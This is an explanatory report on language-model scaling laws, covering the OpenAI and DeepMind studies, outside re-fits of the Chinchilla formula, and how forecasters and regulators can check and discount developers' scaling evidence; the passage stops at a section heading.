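# Relying on scaling evidence held by AI developers: how forecasters and regulators can check it and discount it

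## What scaling laws are, who holds the evidence and who relies on it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the resources used to train an AI model to the model's performance. The best-known scaling laws are for large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. These laws relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the amount of computation used to train it. AI developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, forecasters use them to estimate what future systems will be able to do, and legislators have written rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The public evidence comes mainly from two studies by developers, one published by OpenAI in 2020 and the other by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022. Most of the training runs behind today's leading systems can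 be inspected only by the companies that carried them out.

### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The model's overall loss (L) is the average of these losses over text it did not train on. An average of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.135.

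N is the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable values that training sets, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work backwards and adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The approximation holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

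In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C, the law is L = k/C^α, where k is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. No model can bring the loss to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Many fits therefore include a constant E, the irreducible loss, and let only the remainder follow power laws. If E is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, the reducible loss is 0.3, and halving it lowers the total loss only to 1.85.

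Developers fit these formulas to a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models trained by one recipe at increasing scales. For example, if runs of 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP ended at losses of 3.00, 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12 (invented figures), each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 0.89, and the predicted loss at 10^22 FLOP would be 1.89. The four runs together would use about a ninth of the compute of the run whose result they predict.

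A developer can spend a given compute budget on a large model trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. One way to find it is an IsoFLOP profile, a set of training runs with equal compute and different model sizes. For example, a budget of 10^21 FLOP can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, one with 3 billion on 56 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion on 17 billion tokens. If the range of sizes is wide enough, the final losses plotted against model size form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

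### The OpenAI study of 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. They didn't count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Their training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

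Loss fell as a power law in each of the three resources, provided the other two were not the bottleneck. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network made little difference, and varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. If loss depends almost entirely on scale, outsiders who know N, D and C can predict a model's loss while knowing little else about it.

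The compute exponent of 0.050 is based on an adjusted measure of compute, the least that would have reached a given loss if each training step had used a small enough batch of text. Without this adjustment, the exponent was 0.057. The two exponents give nearly the same loss after a tenfold increase in compute. After a millionfold increase, loss falls to 50 per cent of its original value with the first exponent and 45 per cent with the second.

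This gave developers advice on how to use a growing compute budget. The best model size grew as about C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of training tokens as only C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following this advice would build a model 29 times larger, train it on 3.5 times as much text, and stop while the loss was still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach.

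Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory of why their laws held, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. They also found that two of the laws conflict. At around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text used, so at least one of the laws must stop holding before that point. That was far beyond their own experiments, but DeepMind's main run two years later used about two thirds of that amount of compute.

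### The DeepMind study of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to divide a fixed budget between parameters and tokens, and reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models. The abstract gives the range as 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, although the list of models in the appendix starts at 44 million. They estimated the best split in three ways:

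- In the first approach they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded, at 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss. Optimal model size grew as C^0.50 and tokens as C^0.50.
- The second used IsoFLOP profiles at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with a parabola fitted to each valley. The exponents were 0.49 and 0.51.
- For the third they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs, L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and derived exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 from it.

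In the formula, E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β are not comparable with the much smaller exponents in the OpenAI study (0.076 and 0.095), because α and β describe only the reducible loss, while the OpenAI exponents describe the total loss.

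All three approaches implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal or nearly equal proportion. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would then train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with the earlier study partly to its reliance on smaller models and partly to its use of one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink. Later re-analyses found errors in both groups' fits.

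The rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter also comes from this study. It follows from a table of projections based on the first approach, though the paper does not state it as a rule. In that table, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model needs 205 billion. The third approach gives a much higher ratio for large models, about 61 tokens per parameter at 67 billion parameters.

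To test the advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The fitted formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 and Chinchilla 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's extra text lowered the loss by 0.088, while its smaller size raised it by only 0.031. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

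DeepMind made this prediction from small runs and checked it on a large one, but it had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the numerical precision of the stored parameters and the tokeniser, so the check did not isolate the predicted effect. In a side experiment on a model of 680 million parameters, the first two changes lowered the loss by themselves. DeepMind acknowledged that it had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. It trained Chinchilla once and did not release it. The paper lists the dimensions of 50 model sizes but shows the final losses only in charts, so anyone who wants to repeat the fit has to estimate the losses from those charts.

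### Who relies on the fits

Developers were the first to use scaling laws, because a company that can train its largest model only once has to choose the size beforehand. Timeline modellers, who estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, often project how much compute developers will be able to buy and then need a rule for predicting performance from compute. Forecasters without access to a developer's results can fall behind quickly. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues cited these forecasts and reported a score for Chinchilla that was already above the June 2023 forecast.

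Research institutes supply the compute figures that such models need. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and AI progress is "dominated by scale". A scaling law translates that growth in compute into an expected change in performance.

Regulators rely on scaling evidence when they set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI assumes that scaling up pretraining, the initial long run on general text, is the main source of new capabilities. If developers improve models in other ways, such as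 letting them reason at length before answering, a threshold on training compute may miss the models it was meant to catch. The thresholds assume that dangerous capabilities increase at least roughly with compute, which is a stronger assumption than that loss falls with compute. They do not depend on the exact exponent in a scaling law.

### What outsiders can see of a frontier run

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic inventory of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Thirty-four of the items concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute and methods. The median company satisfied 6 of these 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI satisfied at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. The name of the compute provider was the only item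 that a large majority disclosed, with 9 of the 13 companies doing so.

Developers are also disclosing less. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the items changed between the two years and some became stricter. Individual cases show a decline that doesn't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a training compute figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* records that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

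For someone who wants to check a scaling claim, the usual position is as follows.

| Item | Do outsiders normally see it? | Use in checking a scaling claim |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores at release | Yes, often without the code and prompts needed to repeat them | Ability at a single point |
| The finished model | Yes, through paid access; 5 of the 13 companies also release the parameters | With the parameters in hand, anyone can measure loss on a chosen text |
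| Compute provider, large data centres | Usually | An upper limit on plausible compute |
| Number of parameters (N) | For openly released models; seldom for closed ones | Input to the fit |
| Number and mix of training tokens (D) | Seldom in full | Input to the fit |
| Compute of the final run (C) | Seldom | Input to the fit |
| Compute spent on experiments | Very rarely | Shows how much searching preceded the result |
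| Loss during and at the end of training | Rarely for frontier models | The quantity that the law predicts |
| Scaling ladder and fitted formula | Rarely, and then mostly as a chart | The basis of the prediction |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Almost never | Shows whether the published runs are typical |

The last three rows matter most for a scaling claim, but the index has no item for any of them, so a company could score 100 out of 100 without publishing a loss curve or any small-scale runs.

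### Three questions that need separate answers

People who say that "scaling works" often conflate three questions: whether loss falls predictably, whether useful abilities improve predictably, and whether anyone outside the company can check. The evidence differs a good deal between these questions.

The published evidence that loss follows scaling laws is substantial. Two developers found smooth trends over several orders of magnitude, on different data. DeepMind also tested two further datasets, one of web text and one of computer code, and again found that model size and training data should grow roughly equally. The two groups disagreed about how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and both saw or expected departures from a straight line at larger scales, but neither disputed that loss falls regularly as compute grows.

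Models' abilities follow loss less closely. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on language tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla, for example, predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection, but did worse on 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In college mathematics, it scored 32 per cent to Gopher's 37. Training methods that the classic scaling laws don't cover also affect abilities. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training.

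The legal thresholds show how little can be learned from a loss figure alone. In the DeepMind projections, a compute-optimal model near the EU threshold has 280 billion parameters, and one slightly above the former US threshold has a trillion. For illustration, the fitted formula gives these models losses of about 1.85 and 1.80. The formula does not show whether that difference of 0.05 separates a harmless model from a dangerous one.

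Without access to a developer's evidence, outsiders may be unable to confirm its scaling laws, even if the one for loss is excellent and the one for abilities is fair. They can still estimate how much a published result should change their confidence by using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, using probabilities invented for illustration, a forecaster gives even odds that a company's scaling trend still holds, and the company then publishes a smooth chart. Because the company chooses which charts to release, such a chart might appear with probability 0.9 if the trend holds and 0.6 if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1.5, and the forecaster's confidence should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. An inspector might see the same chart but also have seen every run. Suppose a record that clean would appear with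 probability 0.9 if the trend holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. The ratio is then 9, and the inspector's confidence should rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

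## Re-fitting the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies from what was published

DeepMind showed the final losses of its training runs only as coloured dots on charts, and OpenAI did not list the configurations of the models in its 2020 study. Outside researchers have still checked both studies. They read DeepMind's data off a chart and repeated the fit, which revealed two mistakes behind the published formula. To check OpenAI's study, they trained new models with its original method and then changed one part of the method at a time. This largely explained why the two companies had given such different advice.

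### Recovering 240 training runs from one chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat DeepMind's third approach, which fits L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They took their data from a single scatter plot in which each dot is a training run. A dot's position gives the run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the final loss. DeepMind had saved the plot as a vector graphic, which is a list of drawing instructions, so the file contains every dot's coordinates and colour code.

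The team converted the page to SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and extracted each dot's position and colour. They used the axis labels to convert positions into FLOP and parameters, and the number of training tokens follows from C ≈ 6ND. To get the losses, they matched the colours to the chart's colour bar, which runs from 2.00 to 5.00. The bar has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the team had to assume that the middle of each label lines up with its value.

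This gave them 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs. Five had strangely high losses, up to 70 per cent above those of runs with similar compute. These five runs used large models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the team left them out of its main fit.

They then followed DeepMind's published method on the remaining 240, choosing the five parameters that minimise the sum of the Huber losses between the logarithms of the predicted and observed values. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only in proportion to larger ones, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. An optimiser, which improves the parameters step by step, can stop at a poor solution, so the team started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values. They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which meant drawing 240 runs at random from the 240, allowing repeats, fitting the formula again,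 and doing this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors.

### Two sets of parameters

| Parameter | DeepMind, as printed | DeepMind, unrounded | Re-fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

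The unrounded values come from comments that DeepMind left in the source file of its paper. The differences in E and β are statistically significant. The difference in B looks the largest but is not significant, because a higher B and a higher β largely cancel out over the range of the data. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore take all five parameters from the same fit.

To turn the parameters into advice, one substitutes D = C/(6N) and finds the model size with the lowest loss. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and the best model size grows as C^a with a = β/(α + β). That makes a about 0.46 with DeepMind's values and 0.51 with the re-fit. As an illustration, the formulas give these optimal models for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP:

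| Values used | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Re-fit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The re-fit gives figures close to these, unlike DeepMind's own formula.

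### How the faults showed

One warning sign was that DeepMind's third approach recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, while its other two approaches and Chinchilla itself came out at about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the third approach favoured smaller models, and attributed this to slight curvature in the data combined with a fitting method that gave more weight to runs with more compute. That explanation was plausible, but the same method gives about 20 on the recovered data once the optimiser runs to the end.

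Another sign was a confidence interval that was far too narrow. DeepMind gave an 80 per cent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. The re-fit has a standard error of 0.018, which makes the interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require 50², or 2,500, times as many runs as the 240, which is 600,000. The replication also gives a factor of 2,116, which would mean about 508,000 runs. Either figure is more than a thousand times the number DeepMind trained. DeepMind's table alone could have made a careful reader suspicious, because the interval for the IsoFLOP approach is 72 times as wide and the third approach's estimate of 0.46 lies outside its own interval.

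One of the two causes was rounding. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 matters because the formula raises D to this power, and D is very large. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.34. The predicted loss is then 0.04 too high, about four times the error from reading colours off the chart.

The other cause was that DeepMind's fitting code averaged the errors over all runs, although the paper describes a sum. Optimisers of this kind stop when another step would bring too little improvement. Dividing by several hundred runs made each improvement so small that the program stopped before it had found the best parameters. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared. The program had also stopped early in the bootstrap, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting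 values, which produced the narrow interval.

On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood (higher means a better fit) is 562 for the printed values, 838 for the unrounded values and 880 for the re-fit, so rounding explains most of the poor fit. The early stop distorted the training advice more than rounding did, because correcting it lowers the illustrative ratio above from 59 to 18.

The corrected formula also more than halves the predicted gain from training a smaller model on more data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla after Gopher. With the printed values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's. With the re-fit, the predicted losses are 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 0.026.

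Putting the five odd runs back in raises β to 0.45 and B to 12,530 (standard error 61,650), so these data barely constrain B. The best ratio at Chinchilla's scale moves only to 25.6 tokens per parameter. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, the re-fit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

By then many people had used the faulty values. In a summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list work that relied on them: studies of how to trade training compute against inference compute, a widely read essay on running out of training data, and Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers. An error in β can therefore affect forecasts whose readers have never seen the original fit.

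### An error report on the replication

Derek Jones criticised the replication in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on his blog, Shape of Code. He extracted the data again, directly from the original PDF. His compute figures matched the replication's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10 per cent. He traced the gap to the replication's code, where the team had estimated the height of the axis labels to work out where the values lay. He reported that these positions were wrong and published corrected ones.

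Jones's own calibration relied on a dashed line that he took to mark 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones then checked the neighbouring chart, found the line at 39.554 billion, and noted that this discrepancy was enough to produce the 10 per cent difference.

The coordinates he printed allow a further check. On a logarithmic axis each factor of ten covers the same distance, and in the replication's code that distance is 97.4 units. On that scale the dashed line falls at 39.55 billion, exactly where Jones later found it. His corrected coordinates, still in the post, put it at 40 billion. The evidence in the post therefore supports the replication's positions for the axis labels. The remaining error is about 1 per cent, in a reference line that the code labels as 40 billion.

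The estimates would change little even if Jones's coordinates were right. His bootstrap with them gave E = 1.80, A = 370, B = 2,399, α = 0.33 and β = 0.37, all within about one standard error of the replication's estimates. He could do this work only because Besiroglu and colleagues had published their code.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed mainly about how fast model size should grow with compute, C. OpenAI's estimate was C^0.73, and DeepMind's was roughly C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule for the difference. They showed that a schedule badly matched to the length of training raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

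Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and began by imitating OpenAI's set-up. Their target was OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88. OpenAI adjusted this to the better-known 0.73 to compensate for training its small models on overly large batches of text. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, with 95 per cent intervals. The last column extends each fit to Chinchilla's compute, 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP.

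| Set-up | Exponent a | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the OpenAI study | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) |
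| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) |

OpenAI's compute figures left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer holds 93.5 per cent of the parameters used in the calculation in Porian and colleagues' smallest model, but only 8.4 per cent in their largest. The figures therefore greatly understated the compute that small models used, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

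Warmup is the opening stretch of training, during which the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the model) rises from near zero. OpenAI used the same warmup, equivalent to about 1.57 billion tokens, for models of all sizes. For many small models, the best length of training was shorter than the warmup, so finishing the warmup meant training them for too long. Porian and colleagues set the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

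Matching the learning rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although DeepMind had attributed the gap to mismatched decay. The team closed most of the remaining gap by choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. With OpenAI's fixed batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

The last column extrapolates the fits to Chinchilla's compute, which is 23,000 times the largest budget used in the fits (about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP). At that scale, the changes in the exponent and the fitted constant together lower the recommended model size from 3 trillion parameters to 77 billion.

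Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured DeepMind's answer. They estimated that ideal tuning would shift the exponent by less than 0.032, away from OpenAI's. Their runs were also much smaller than DeepMind's. But they found nearly the same exponent, 0.518, on a second dataset, and they published their data and code. The whole project took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a per cent of Chinchilla's training compute, so a university group can run such a check.

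In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. By their formula, the vocabulary parameters that OpenAI left out make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters, but about 0.3 per cent of one with 70 billion. They assumed DeepMind's formula, generated artificial training curves for models of OpenAI's sizes, and counted parameters as OpenAI had. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's values and 0.78 with the re-fitted ones. They also trained five models, none above 5 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters.

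Their method also accounts for most of the gap between the two studies' loss exponents. OpenAI reported that loss falls as C^-0.057. The DeepMind formula implies that the reducible loss falls as C^-0.155, or C^-0.178 with the re-fitted values. When Pearce and Song imitated OpenAI's counting and model sizes and dropped the constant E, the artificial data gave exponents of 0.066 and 0.069. A forecaster who compares exponents from two studies without checking how each treats E and counts parameters may mistake a difference in method for a disagreement about AI progress.

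The algebra assumes DeepMind's formula, so it can show that OpenAI's result is roughly what one would expect if the formula is right, but not that the formula is right. The new training runs are stronger evidence because they did not use DeepMind's data. The two papers differ on how much each cause contributed, partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and did not consider warmup. They agree that counting was the largest single cause and that learning-rate decay was not the main one.

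### How well the 20-to-1 rule holds up

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has survived these corrections. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy and showed that it hardly affects the rule. DeepMind's appendix lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. A standard formula applied to those dimensions gives a different count for every model, with an average gap of 7.4 per cent and a maximum of 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which counts more parameters for one component of the network, reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts.

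Schaeffer and colleagues ran the replication's code with all three sets of counts. None of the five fitted parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20. They then introduced deliberate errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number shifted the ratio but kept it constant across budgets, and random errors mainly widened the uncertainty. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every count, or subtracting one, changed the results more. Shifts of up to 40 million moved α between 0.20 and 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the vocabulary is roughly this kind of error, because it removes a far larger share of a small model than of a large one.

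This is good evidence that the 20-to-1 rule doesn't depend on exact parameter counts. It is weak evidence about errors in the losses, because all the tests used the same points from the same chart. It also doesn't narrow the range of 4 to 40 at the largest budgets.

DeepMind's IsoFLOP method can also give a biased answer, which complicates using its other approaches as a standard. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this bias even on artificial data without noise. The valley in an IsoFLOP profile is not a true parabola, and unless α and β are equal, the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off. With DeepMind's exponents, the error is 0.3 per cent if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1 per cent if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times it. Ranges that are not centred on the best size can add larger errors.

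Czech and colleagues also read the data points off a chart in Meta's report on Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They recovered Meta's published exponent of 0.537 exactly. Compared with a direct fit of the full formula, the parabolas gave about 60 per cent too many tokens, which would waste around 6.5 per cent of the training budget. When the team removed badly centred and nearly flat profiles, the two methods almost agreed. Agreement between methods therefore supports a fit, but disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong.

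### A procedure for checking a published fit

*(Mis)Fitting (2025)*, a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that they often omit details needed to repeat the work, which makes such checks difficult. It offers a checklist covering the form of the law, the training set-up, the collection of data and the fitting algorithm. The cases above suggest doing the checks in the following order.

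1. Collect the formula, the parameters and the stated uncertainty, and look for more digits in appendices, code and source files. Before using a rounded exponent, work out how much the last digit changes the predicted loss at the scale of interest.
2. Ask for the data. If the developer refuses, look for charts saved as vector graphics. Calibrate each axis against at least two known values, check that the steps on a logarithmic axis are equal, and test the result on a run whose size and compute appear in the text.
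3. Write down what N and C include. Recalculate the parameter counts from the models' dimensions, with and without the vocabulary and the last layer.
4. Subtract the published formula's predictions from the observed losses. The differences should scatter around zero, with no trend in model size, data or compute.
5. Repeat the fit by the stated method, from many starting values and with a second optimiser. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law (2025)*, another survey, warns that the choice of optimiser, error measure or starting values can each change the result markedly. If the new fit is clearly better by the developer's own measure, the original program probably stopped early.
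6. Bootstrap the fit and compare the intervals with the published ones. If the published interval is k times narrower, it would have taken about k² times as many runs.
7. Calculate the best model size and number of tokens for a budget that the developer has actually used. Compare them with the results of its other methods and with the model it built.
8. Repeat the fit without the outliers, without the smallest models and with the other parameter counts. Keep only the conclusions that survive, and pass the full range on to any forecast.

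### Faults that a re-fit cannot detect

Even a re-fit that agrees with the published result can leave serious faults untouched:

- **Poor training recipes.** In Porian and colleagues' imitation of the OpenAI study, the power law fitted the estimated best model sizes almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit), although the exponent was 0.835 instead of about 0.5. Only new training runs revealed the problem.
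- **Missing runs.** The replication recovered 245 of more than 400 runs. A chart gives no clue to what its makers left out, or why.
- **Wrong measurements.** Anyone who reads losses off a chart gets the losses that the developer plotted. If the developer measured them badly, or on text that the models had already seen in training, the re-fit inherits the error.
- **Errors in counting that affect every run.** If a paper does not give the models' dimensions, outsiders can't recalculate N, and a fixed error in the counts can bend the law while leaving a good fit.
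- **Failure beyond the data.** Formulas that fit the same runs equally well can differ widely at a thousand times the compute.
- **Changes since publication.** A correct fit to runs from 2022 describes the data, architecture and training methods of 2022, and the developer may have replaced all three.

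## Measuring how much a published fit leaves open

Even a fit with no mistakes can leave a forecast undetermined, because very different parameter values can match the same training runs almost equally well but give different predictions at larger scales. The table illustrates this with two invented laws, where x is training compute divided by 10^18 FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | L = 3.00/x^0.05 | L = 1 + 2.012/x^0.083 |
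|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 10^19 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 10^20 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 10^21 | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 1.60 | 1.71 |

Over the first four rows, the two laws' predicted losses differ by at most 0.012, which is about how accurately researchers could read DeepMind's losses off its chart. Researchers can't tell the laws apart using runs of this size, because the second law's steeper exponent makes up for its higher irreducible loss. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predictions differ by 0.11. Reaching a loss of 1.71 takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP under the second law, 3.8 times the 8 × 10^22 FLOP it takes under the first.

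### Why the usual search returns an arbitrary fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much a published fit leaves open. A fitting program minimises a fitting error, a single number measuring how far the predictions are from the observed losses. The near-optimal set contains every choice of parameters whose fitting error is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible. Statisticians use the term Rashomon effect when many different models are equally good.

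In DeepMind's third approach, which many later studies copied, the program runs an optimiser from a grid of starting values and keeps the best result. But the fitting error has several low points, some of them in long, almost flat valleys. The grid and the stopping rule affect where the optimiser stops, and both vary between studies. The program reports one fit, without showing how much lower the error could go or which other fits would do as well.

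A finer grid usually helps, but not always. On data from Meta's Llama 3 report, a search from 32 starting points reached a lower error than one from 3,125. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* reports a similar case, in which an optimiser started from DeepMind's published parameters returned nearly the same ones, although a full grid search on the same data found a better fit.

### Guaranteed bounds

Mlodozeniec and Frei replace the grid search with branch-and-bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. They first describe each power-law term by two new parameters: its value at the smallest scale in the data, and e^-α, which is higher the more slowly the term shrinks. Raising E or any of the new parameters can then only raise the predicted losses, never lower them. The search runs as follows:

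1. Take a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. With every parameter at its lower limit, the formula gives the lowest loss that any fit in the box can predict for a run. The upper limits give the highest.
2. If the observed loss lies outside this range, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the range. These unavoidable misses, combined over all runs, give a minimum fitting error for the box.
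3. Discard the box if its minimum is above the error of the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut it in half and repeat.
4. Stop when the best fit's error is within the chosen tolerance of the lowest minimum among the remaining boxes. Within the limits set at the start, no other fit can be better by more than the tolerance.

A second search bounds the forecast. To find the upper bound, it examines boxes in descending order of the highest loss their fits could predict at the target scale, discards those that can't contain a near-optimal fit, and stops at the first box that contains only near-optimal fits (with a little slack). To find the lower bound, it does the same in ascending order of the lowest loss.

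Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial data points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2 per cent noise, and fitted E + A/C^α to them. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, two fits with errors within 1 per cent of the optimum differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The guaranteed range for the loss at that point was 0.12 to 0.24.

These data were designed to be ambiguous, using a curve made of two power laws with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33. Continuing that curve to the target scale gives a true loss of about 0.045, far below the guaranteed range. The bounds cover every near-optimal fit of the chosen formula, but they aren't guaranteed to contain the true loss if the formula is wrong. Here, the formula's irreducible-loss term, E, was fitted to a bend in a curve that had no irreducible loss.

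### Four real ladders

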